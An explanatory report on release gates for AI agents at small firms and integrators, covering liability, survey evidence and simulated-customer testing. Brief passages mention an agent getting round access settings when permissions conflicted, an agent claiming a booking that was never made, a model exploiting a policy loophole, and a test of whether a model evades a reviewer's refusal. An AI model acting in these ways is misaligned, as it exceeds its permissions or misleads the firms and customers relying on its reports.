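# How small firms and integrators decide whether an AI agent is ready to release

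## What a release gate is and who takes the decision

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain how to return a pair of shoes, while an agent can also look up the order, check the date, send a return label and refund the money. Definitions vary, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official guidance of Singapore's digital regulator, describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. How much harm a mistake can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions, and on how freely it chooses its steps. For example, an agent that can only read a shop's order records may misinform a customer, but one that can also issue refunds may give away the shop's money.

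A release gate is the point at which a person or a program compares the evidence about an agent with set criteria and decides whether it can go live with real customers. Firms that build agents still have to make this decision even though most of them do not train the model inside. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams, from start-ups to global companies, that had agents in use or on trial. Seventeen of them relied on closed models. The developer of a closed model lets others send it text and get text back but keeps the model itself private.

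*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate at Protom, an Italian IT consulting firm, for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The software returns one of four verdicts (promote, manual review, block, or "not evaluable" when evidence is missing), and a consultant reviews every verdict except promote. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a program selects one of three actions: promote the new version, hold it or roll back.

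### The refund agent, an invented example

In an invented example, an online shop with 1,000 customer conversations a month hires a six-person firm to build an AI agent for returns and refunds. The firm rents a model from a large developer, writes instructions that set out the shop's returns policy, and gives the agent tools to look up an order, send a return label, issue a refund and pass the conversation to a member of staff. Before launch, the firm runs the agent through 100 simulated conversations. It sets a pass mark of 90%, so the agent may go live if at least 90 of them go well.

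The six-person firm is the integrator, a firm that builds or adapts an agent for a particular client, usually using another company's model. The shop is the client, the firm in whose name the agent acts. If the shop had subscribed to a ready-made refund agent, it would have dealt with a vendor, a firm that sells agents or a platform for building them.

The 100 conversations form a simulation suite, a set of scripted situations in which the agent deals with simulated users (language models playing the customers) and test copies of the shop's real systems. A grader, which can be a rule, a person or a language model, marks each conversation as passed or failed. The pass criteria set out in writing what counts as success or failure and how many failures the firms will tolerate. The pass mark is the lowest score at which the whole suite counts as passed.

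### Who can see and change what

The refund agent has a short supply chain. A developer trains the model, and a platform provider rents out the software that connects it to tools, instructions and logs. The integrator builds the agent on that platform, and the client puts it in front of customers. IMDA adds the suppliers of individual tools and the end users, and notes that one company can hold several positions at once, as a shop would if it built its own agent. The term "deployer" can refer to different positions in this chain. In the EU's AI Act it means the client, whereas *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the firm in the middle that adapts the model.

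| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, its training data, its own safety tests | The model, and how long old versions stay available | The shop's policy and what the agent does there |
| Platform provider | Its own software and any instructions it adds | The links between model and tools, the default controls | The inside of a closed model, the shop's business |
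| Integrator | Its own instructions and tools, the model's replies, the test results | Instructions, tools, tests, the choice of model | The inside of the model, instructions that others add |
| Client | Its orders, payments and complaints | Its returns policy, the agent's access to its systems, whether the agent stays live | Often the integrator's instructions and tests |

The integrator can send the model ten thousand messages and study the replies, but it cannot inspect the model to find out why it treats one excuse for a late return as better than another. The client often has a similarly limited view of the integrator's work, and may never see the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) or the list of test situations. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with the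 firm that has it. Their paper, which is a legal analysis and not a survey of integrators, describes a developer that knows how its model tends to fail but not what people will use it for, and a client that knows the use but may not know how the model fails.

Some faults belong to no single party. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts, gives an example. Each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt but can see only that one. If the agent starts to treat some groups of customers worse than others, the integrator cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination.

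The integrator does not fully control what it has tested. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become tailored to one model's behaviour, so switching to a newer, more capable model can break a working agent. At least one team kept an old model running beside the new one for this reason. IMDA suggests that a change of model may call for a full review, while a small change to the prompt can be given a lighter one. On that view, a release decision applies to one version of the agent and no longer applies when something important that the agent depends on changes.

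A client can ask its supplier for information about the agent that it cannot see for itself. IMDA advises client firms to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and to request disclosures about what the agent can do and logs of the tools it has used. If the supplier cannot provide these, the client can give the agent a narrower job, such as one without access to sensitive data. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and that when a firm further down the chain turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with that firm unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so this duty would not normally apply, and the integrator depends on the contract and on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

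### Who answers for the agent

According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed the agent. A business that neither prepares the agent properly nor checks that its supplier has done so may break the law, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance counts testing before deployment as a crucial part of that preparation.

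Reed and colleagues object to placing the full burden on any one party, because that party would become liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the client mainly responsible but have regulators take account of what each of the others contributed, knew and could have prevented. Their proposal grew out of fields such as data protection and financial services, where clients have compliance departments, but the worry behind it is practical. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews with engineers, which Widder and Nafus published in 2023, to argue that in a system of many separate parts people may answer only for the part they control and overlook harm elsewhere in the chain.

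The shop can hand over the testing but not the responsibility. The integrator decides whether the agent is ready to deliver, and the shop decides whether to accept it. If the shop accepts the integrator's 90% figure without checking it, the integrator has in effect made both decisions.

### Why ordinary software tests do not settle it

Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so a programmer can write down the right answer, run the test once and rely on the result until someone changes the code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why this doesn't work for agents. A model's output is partly random, so a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the agent. Often there is also no single right answer. A good reply to an angry customer can take many forms, and a test loose enough to accept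 all of them may also accept a bad one.

Even a carefully built test can mark a conversation wrongly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a flight-booking task in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test recorded a failure, though the customer got a better result than the expected solution would have given. Anthropic counts this as a creative success. A shop might object to an agent that finds loopholes in its returns policy, and no software test can decide which view is right.

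A test also has to cover what the agent does. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the connected systems at the end. An agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A test of the refund agent therefore has to check the payment system (or a test copy of it) as well as the conversation. The agent can also pay the right sum to the right customer but skip the identity check. Huo and colleagues stress that many failures show up only in the transcript's record of intermediate steps. They recommend a full run in a copy of the live environment, checking which records the agent changed and which outside services it called. IMDA gives similar advice, and adds that firms should run the same tests several times and weigh realism against the danger of giving an unproven agent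 tools that affect the real world.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no accepted measure of how thoroughly an agent has been tested. For conventional code, a programmer can at least measure the share of lines that the tests have run. Practitioners testing agents use their own judgement to decide which unusual cases to include and how many failures to accept.

Ordinary tests can still show that the refund tool rejects any amount above a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output, but they can't show that the model will call the tool only when the customer is entitled to a refund. That depends on how the model, the instructions and the surrounding software work together, so a model's high score on somebody else's test is weak evidence about the shop's agent.

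### The contrast with frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, also make release decisions, and these get much more public attention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one. The company judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards in such cases and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, another frontier developer,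 version 3.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

Like a small integrator's gate, this one has a threshold, some evidence and a decision. But the frontier developer is deciding whether anyone could use a model to cause severe harm, or whether the model could cause it by acting on its own, while the integrator is deciding whether one agent does one job acceptably for one client. Clearance for Astra therefore doesn't show whether an agent built on it will honour a 30-day returns period.

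Some of the developer's evidence does carry over. OpenAI tested what Astra did after an automatic reviewer refused one of its actions, and the model never tried to get around the refusal. That is encouraging for an integrator that plans to set a refund limit for its agent. But OpenAI used its own reviewer and its own simulated office tasks, so the integrator would still have to test its own limit.

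### What the integrator and the shop must settle

Before the refund agent goes live, the two firms have five things to settle.

1. The situations. A hundred polite customers with a receipt and an unopened box would prove very little. The CMA guidance happens to discuss a refund agent, and it suggests some harder cases: faulty goods, a change of mind and a shop's own extended returns period can each bring different time limits or amounts.
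2. The grader. A few lines of code can check the sum in the test payment system. Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly is a matter for a person or a second language model.
3. The criteria. Suppose the agent pays the right refund after asking for the order number three times. Somebody has to write down beforehand whether that is a pass, and the integrator and the shop may not want the same answer.
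4. The decision rule. A pass mark of 90% tolerates ten failures in 100 and treats them all alike, so ten clumsy replies and ten refunds to the wrong person give the same score. The firms may want to add a hard block, a single finding that stops release whatever the other scores are. They also need to know how much 100 conversations can prove about the next 1,000, which is a question of statistics.
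5. The person who signs. IMDA illustrates the division of duties with separate leaders, product teams and security teams, and six people cannot fill all those posts. At Protom, as Zeloni and colleagues put it, consultants must be able to defend every automated decision they sign. In the six-person firm the signature will probably come from whoever built the agent, and at the shop from someone who knows the returns policy by heart and has never seen the prompt.

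## What small firms do before release

Researchers have hardly studied how a firm of six people decides that an agent is ready to release. The nearest evidence is a survey of 27 young companies, a study of teams whose agents are already in use, and a trade publication's reader surveys, which mostly reach larger firms. All of these rely on people's descriptions of their own firm's practice, which nobody checked against the firm's records.

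### Young companies with few written criteria

For *AlphaEval* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues asked 50 AI product companies with ties to a start-up accelerator (a programme that funds and advises young firms) how they test. Twenty-seven answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Sixteen of them aimed their product mainly at other businesses and eight mainly at consumers. The paper gives percentages, but counts are easier to judge with so few companies.

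| How the company evaluates its product | Companies | Share of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 7 | 25.9% |
| A small set of examples that someone inspects by hand | 9 | 33.3% |
| Structured test sets with automated evaluation | 3 | 11.1% |
| Live comparison of versions, with the results feeding back into development | 6 | 22.2% |
| No figure given | 2 | 7.4% |

(The questionnaire offered five answers to this question and the paper gives figures for four, which leaves two companies unaccounted for.)

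Of the 27, 16 had either no criteria or a few examples that somebody looks through. Only three relied mainly on something like the refund agent's 100 simulated conversations. The six with live comparisons, mostly companies that had already grown, used A/B testing, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the firm compares the results. This can be good evidence, but it arrives only after some customers have used the new version.

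In 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers. The remaining three relied entirely on user feedback after release, so they effectively had no release gate.

Lu and colleagues also asked whether, after each change of model or prompt, the company was confident that the new version was better. Seventeen companies had low confidence, two had none and seven had high confidence (one did not yet update often enough to answer). As the paper reports them, the answer options paired high confidence with having an established evaluation system and low confidence with lacking one, so a company with good tests but low confidence seems to have had no option that fit. The answers therefore can't show that better testing makes firms more confident.

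A six-person firm that has to repeat its release decision after each model change, with a developer testing between other jobs, has good reason to be unsure of the result. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a live system in the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the change itself, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

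The sample is also small. Even if the 27 companies had been drawn at random from all young AI companies, seven out of 27 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 13% and 45%. The sample was not random, since all the companies had ties to one accelerator and almost half of those invited did not reply. Eight were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot, and Lu and colleagues do not say whether the seven without criteria were among them. If most of them were, the finding is much less alarming. Lu and colleagues grouped companies by stage, not headcount, and their survey covered AI products in general, so some of these may not be agents. They also had a use for the result, since they cite the survey as the motive for their own benchmark, which turns companies' requirements into tests.

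A folder of good examples to check by hand is a reasonable place to start, but it is weakest at catching unstable or inconsistent outputs, the most common technical complaint among these companies. Sixteen of the 27 named this problem, while four named safety or compliance. If an agent gets a case right four times in five, it will usually pass when someone checks that case once. Researchers at Princeton who measure agents' reliability found little progress on consistency, though safety had improved noticeably. They want firms to set minimum levels for both before deployment.

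### Teams whose agents are already in use

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between July and October 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 that described an agent in production or on trial. They found interviewees through their professional network and further introductions, and survey respondents largely through events and an online course at Berkeley. Every survey question was optional, so some percentages rest on fewer than 30 answers. The paper does not break its main results down by company size. Pan and colleagues offer the findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

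Another limit is that the study included only agents that had reached real users, so it doesn't show whether the teams that gave up had done anything different.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected answers). They compared versions on live users, gathered feedback and watched the agent at work. Of the five teams that built a set, one started from scratch with answers from experts, and four used material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

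The reasons they gave matter for integrators. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team found standard tests unworkable because each client had its own tools and local style of dialogue. The refund agent's builder would have the same problem with its second client, whose returns policy and order system would be different. A large vendor can spread the cost of a test suite over hundreds of customers, while an integrator may have to pay for much of it again with every contract. One team in the study had given up automated methods and adjusted the agent by hand for each client until the feedback was good.

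Thirty-one survey respondents described how they evaluate their agents, and they could name several methods. Twenty-three (74%) relied on people, 16 (52%) on an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades the output, and 13 (42%) on rules. The 74%, the study's best-known figure, includes experts who read trial answers before launch, operators who approve each action after launch, and end users who confirm that an answer is right. It is therefore easy to misread as a measure of testing before release. Only the experts' review provides evidence for the release decision, while the other checks allow a firm to release an agent without much evidence.

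### How limits stand in for tests

Pan and colleagues found that respondents most often ranked reliability as their top problem, yet their agents had reached users. The researchers attribute this to teams restricting what an agent can do until its mistakes are tolerable.

A little arithmetic shows why this works. For one kind of action, such as issuing a refund,

expected monthly loss = number of actions × chance that an action is wrong × average cost of a wrong action.

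A simulation suite is meant to measure the middle term, which is the hard one. Limits reduce the other two, and a firm can often verify those limits by reading its own code. Suppose the integrator caps automatic refunds at €50 each and €1,000 a month in total, and sends everything else to staff. Then the shop can lose at most €1,000 a month in wrongful automatic refunds, even if the agent gets every one wrong. The cap is ordinary software, so the firm can check it with an ordinary test instead of simulated conversations.

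The interviewed teams used several versions of this idea:

- Six let the agent read but not change anything. One such agent writes bug reports and proposes a plan, and human engineers carry it out.
- Three kept the agent in a sandbox, a copy cut off from the live system. One agent that moves old code to a new system works in a mirrored copy, and the team merges its changes only after software checks.
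- One put a layer of simplified tools between the agent and the live system.
- One gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it. That team still found this difficult, because the agent could get round the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

The last case is a warning that a limit replaces a test only if it holds, and somebody has to test that as well.

Most teams also limit how far the agent runs without human intervention. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent takes no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. Short runs help because the chance of an error grows with each step. In a hypothetical example where each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, a run of five steps succeeds about 90% of the time,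 a run of ten about 82% and a run of fifty about 36%. A person who checks the work after five steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Firms also limit agents by choosing who uses them. Fifty-two per cent of the surveyed agents mainly served the firm's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Interviewed teams said they deliberately started with internal users, because a colleague who gets a wrong answer can ask someone nearby.

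The research firm Gartner (2025) found similar caution among 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three quarters had piloted or deployed some kind of agent or were doing so, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones.

However, limits of this kind do not prevent some harms. Sixty-nine per cent of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential or sensitive data (fewer than 30 respondents answered that question), and an agent with read-only access can still show one customer's order to another. A cap on refunds does not protect a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses. The refusal costs the shop no money at the time, so it may not appear in the accounts, but it may break consumer law.

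Human approval also takes time. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, where a delay of minutes or hours does little harm. The refund agent talks to customers live, so staff can't read every sentence before the customer does, though they can approve its refunds the next morning.

### When larger firms' agents pass and then fail

A firm with more money might build the test suite that these teams lack. VentureBeat, an American technology news site, surveyed readers on how much they trust such tests, and the answers were not very reassuring.

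Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, compares the July and August surveys. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisations already allowed some changes to live systems on automated results alone, or were building towards it within a year. By August, this had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

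The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so the fall may not hold for companies in general. The mix of respondents also changed, with people who have the final say on AI purchases making up 44% of the July group and 53% of the 140 in August. This change probably doesn't explain the fall. Final buyers were more willing than the rest to do without human approval in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. Among final buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%. The two groups may also have differed in some way that VentureBeat did not measure.

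VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), puts the share allowing or building towards such changes at 66% of all 157 respondents, including those with no autonomous agents. The August figure on the same basis is 47%, so the difference is in the same direction as in the first comparison.

These percentages come from the June questionnaire, which asked whether an organisation would let an autonomous agent put a code or system change into production with no human check. Deciding what an agent may do to live software is not quite the same as deciding whether the agent is ready to release. A firm could answer no and still release a refund agent based on a test score. The answers do show how far people trust an automated result on its own.

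The other August finding is closer to the refund agent's case. Of respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least once in the past 12 months, an agent or another feature built on a language model passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers. This is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how many bad agents the tests miss. A company that released fifty features and had one fail counts the same as one whose only feature failed. The failures in the June survey ranged from an incorrect output to a broken workflow, so they were not all serious. The 61% is also not clearly a rise from June's 50%, because the June figure seems to include the 8% who run no tests before release. Excluding them raises the June figure to about 54%.

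Even at organisations with far more staff than a small integrator, agents that passed evaluation could still fail. In the June survey, 29% of respondents chose poor alignment with real-world outcomes as their main reason for distrusting automated evaluations, the most common choice. Only 5% said they trusted such evaluations fully. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that this share had nearly tripled a month later, while the rate of failures after a pass stayed about the same. The share fell back in August, so these swings may reflect who happened to answer as much as what companies believe.

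In the July survey, organisations that had suffered such a failure trusted automated evaluation less, yet they were moving faster to give their agents autonomy. They may be reckless, or they may release more agents, which would give them both more failures and more reason to automate the checking.

### Firms outside the technology sector

There is little data on small firms outside the technology sector, and none of these studies follows a shop, a clinic or a builder's merchant as it decides whether to accept an agent from an integrator. All the companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed make AI products. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) covers 12 companies in several fields, but only three had fewer than 100 employees, and the paper looks at the AI tools that companies use to develop their own software.

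Pan and colleagues found agents in 26 fields. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common, while construction, travel, beauty and the paint industry each appeared once. In VentureBeat's June survey, 23% of respondents worked in technology or software, 15% in retail or consumer goods, 12% in health and 10% in manufacturing. Most therefore worked outside technology and software, but VentureBeat does not break the answers down by industry. It does compare companies by size and finds little difference. Of those with fewer than 2,500 employees, 48% had seen a pass followed by a failure, compared with 54% of larger ones. The smallest companies in that comparison have 100 employees.

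Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found the same tight limits that Pan and colleagues describe. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and decide. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. These are also very large organisations, with many engineers and credit analysts to review the agents' work. A firm with four staff might adopt the same limits but would struggle to find enough people to do the reviewing.

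### Negligence or good sense

Pan and colleagues argue that teams deliberately choose simple, controllable designs because these give reliable results and let them work quickly. They lean against the view that firms are negligent when they release agents to the public based on a few examples and a good impression.

Deciding between the two requires knowing whether the firms with the weakest tests also set the tightest limits on what their products may do. None of these studies shows that. Lu and colleagues report how companies test but not what their products are permitted to do. Pan and colleagues report both, but don't show how testing and limits are related across their sample. Without that evidence, the question has to be settled separately for each use.

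The informal check before release looks sensible for an agent that drafts something for an expert to approve. The expert would have had to do the work anyway, and each correction can become a new test case. Several interviewed teams built their test sets this way, starting with a few model answers and adding real cases as experts reviewed them. The nine companies with hand-checked examples may be at an early stage of the same process.

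Human review can also take little staff time at a small firm. Suppose 300 of the shop's 1,000 monthly conversations end in a proposed refund, and a member of staff needs two minutes to check each one. That adds up to ten hours a month, which may well be less work than building and maintaining a serious simulation suite. At ten times the volume, review takes 100 hours a month, and the shop will start to question whether the agent is worth having. Someone who has approved 280 correct refunds in a row may also check the next one less carefully.

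An informal approach is much harder to justify when the agent deals with customers directly and the firm plans to learn from its mistakes after launch, because the firm has to notice those mistakes. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of organisations monitored only whether the agent was running, and 23% had automatic checks on whether its answers were right. Monitoring only whether an agent is running would not detect that it had refused a valid refund.

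The seven companies with no explicit criteria are the hardest to defend, at least if any of them already had customers. Limits and human review can make up for a thin test suite, but only if somebody has decided what counts as a mistake. The reviewer has to know which refunds to reject, and whoever sets the €1,000 cap has to decide that the shop can bear to lose €1,000. Writing this down for a returns agent would take perhaps an afternoon, so a shortage of staff or money is a weak excuse. A shop whose supplier had no criteria would also have very little to show the CMA if asked how it had prepared its agent.

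## How simulated customers test an agent

Once the integrator and the shop have written down what counts as a mistake, they need conversations in which the agent could make one. Testing on real customers would expose those customers to the agent's mistakes. Paying people to play customers after every prompt change soon gets expensive, so the usual approach is to simulate the customers.

### One simulated conversation

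The best-documented design is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), from Sierra, a vendor of customer service agents. It uses two imaginary businesses. One is an online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks. The other is an airline with 50 tasks.

In one of the shop's tasks, a model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model must make both requests together. If the shop allows only one, Davis wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the instructions, she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

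The agent doesn't see this instruction. It has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis can't do both. The agent has to confirm who she is, find the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, give her both figures, get her consent, and then record a return of the water bottle and nothing else. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, much as a real customer would.

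The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or when the agent has taken 30 actions, with each reply or tool call counting as one. A program then compares the test database with the one correct final state. A simulated customer that ends the conversation too early can therefore make a run fail through no fault of the agent.

The tools enforce some of the business's rules. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy document, and these are the ones that need simulated conversations. The airline's free baggage allowance, for instance, depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

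The simulated customer's wording changes each time a scenario runs, so a firm can repeat the scenario to see whether the agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues paid about 38 cents per retail conversation for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer. At those prices, which are for models from 2023 and 2024, the refund agent's 100 conversations would cost about $61. The staff time to write the scenarios would cost far more.

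### What commercial suites add

Sierra's *Simulations*, a product page, describes the same pattern with a language model as the judge. A client can create simulated customers who speak different languages, vary in tone or struggle with technology, and can set what the agent knows at the start, such as whether the customer has logged in. The software drafts test cases from the client's procedures, help articles, past coaching transcripts and conversation flows. The client can rerun them after every update and hold back a release that fails. *From AI Agent Demo to Production* (Yu, 2026) presents a similar approach from Arklex AI that uses invented customer personas and automatic tests before each release.

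Sierra reports that its clients run over 35,000 tests a day, and credits the tests for "resolution rates of up to 90%". The 90% figure is a best case from a vendor's sales page, with no comparison to similar agents that went live without simulations.

For a six-person firm, the automatic drafting may be the most valuable part, since teams tend to skip writing test cases themselves. But the drafted cases can miss situations that the policy doesn't cover. If the shop's policy doesn't mention gifts, the agent has no rule for a customer returning a present without a receipt, and test cases drafted from that policy may well omit gift returns too.

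### Where the scenarios come from

The shop's past support tickets are the obvious place to start, because they show which problems customers have and roughly how often. To turn a ticket into a scenario, someone has to remove the personal data, put a matching order in the test database, write the simulated customer's hidden instruction and decide on the right ending.

That last step takes more care than it seems to, because if the instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to receive the money, the simulated customer may choose the original card in one run and a gift card in the next, and a good agent will fail half the time. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction by hand, then repeatedly ran it, read the conversation and tightened the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that almost never succeeded. Even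 so, a typo or an unclear instruction caused four of the 40 retail failures they read.

Staff can supply cases that are rare in the tickets but expensive, such as a customer who returns an empty box. The agent's earlier failures also belong in the suite, because a prompt change that fixes one fault can bring back another. A builder who keeps adjusting the prompt until these cases pass learns little from the result, so it is worth keeping some cases hidden from the builder during development.

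Generated personas are the cheapest source of test conversations and the easiest to overrate. Testing 25 problems with four personas each produces 100 conversations, but the firm still has only 25 chances to find an error such as a misunderstood returns policy.

Yao and colleagues also deleted the policy from the agent's instructions and ran the tests again, an experiment that a small firm could copy in an afternoon. With GPT-4o as the agent, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, apparently because the retail rules were close to common sense. If the refund agent scores 90% with the policy and 87% without it, its scenarios barely test the policy. The firm then needs more scenarios in which this shop's rules differ from a typical shop's.

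### People in place of the simulator

Two research groups have since had people play the customers in τ-bench's tasks and compared them with simulated customers, using the same agent for both. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

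In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, ran into a login error, tried a username and then couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, the agent found the order immediately, and GPT-4o then confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. It needed three turns, compared with the person's eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. After a setback, simulated customers also tended to try another approach politely, whereas a person might call the shop's fees ridiculous.

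Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons in an index of likeness. For each behaviour they calculate

likeness = 2 × the lower rate ÷ (simulator's rate + people's rate) × 100.

One index scores how closely simulated customers match people, averaging six parts. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how much information they give at once, questions and doubts, and reactions to errors. The fifth covers whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with people, and the sixth covers whether the simulator rates the conversation as people do. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity score of about 48 out of 100 for politeness. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the full index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

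An integrator shouldn't choose a simulator by this index alone, because it gives conversational style as much weight as task results. A simulator that imitates customers' style poorly can still give a useful estimate of how often the agent completes tasks correctly. GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores for imitating people's style, 31.5 out of 100. But when tasks were grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of only 9.6 percentage points. The difference between two groups of people was 8.1 points.

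Telling the simulator to be more human helps less than one might expect. In a small trial on 50 tasks, researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration.

| Measure | People | Default simulator | With the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
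| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average error in the agent's success rate | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| Index of likeness | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and less forthcoming, as intended. But the simulator also became too hesitant and showed less emotion, and its estimate of the agent's success got worse.

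### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that simulated the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks for each number of successes from none to five, so the simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. These averages are close, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three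 of the five runs, it succeeded in only 39.0%.

The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about one time in three, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though that drop is based on only three tasks.

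The agent's success rate also differed between groups of customers. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. A firm relying on the simulated rate of 50% would have been almost exactly right about the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't isolate what in the conversations caused the gap. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

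Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to assign fault. They blamed the simulated customer alone for 40% of the failures in simulation, while Yao and colleagues had put that share at no more than 4%. The two teams studied different tasks (retail and airline) and used different models to play the customer, but a tenfold difference suggests that they also judged the customer's fault by different standards. A firm can't assume that either figure applies to its own tests, so it has to read its own failed conversations.

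When people played the customer, the customer was at fault in 62.2% of the failures. Role-play makes this figure harder to apply to real customers, because a participant may misread a task sheet about someone else's luggage, a mistake the owner would be unlikely to make. Participants also lose nothing when a refund goes wrong, so they may give up sooner or complain less than real customers. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which participants had played their part badly, so the results may underrepresent careless customers, who are hard for an agent to serve.

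Both agents are now old. A newer model may cope better with a customer who gives only half the facts, which would bring simulated and real success rates closer together. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the simulators ranked in much the same order. They didn't repeat the conversations with people, though, so the size of the gap for an agent built today is unknown.

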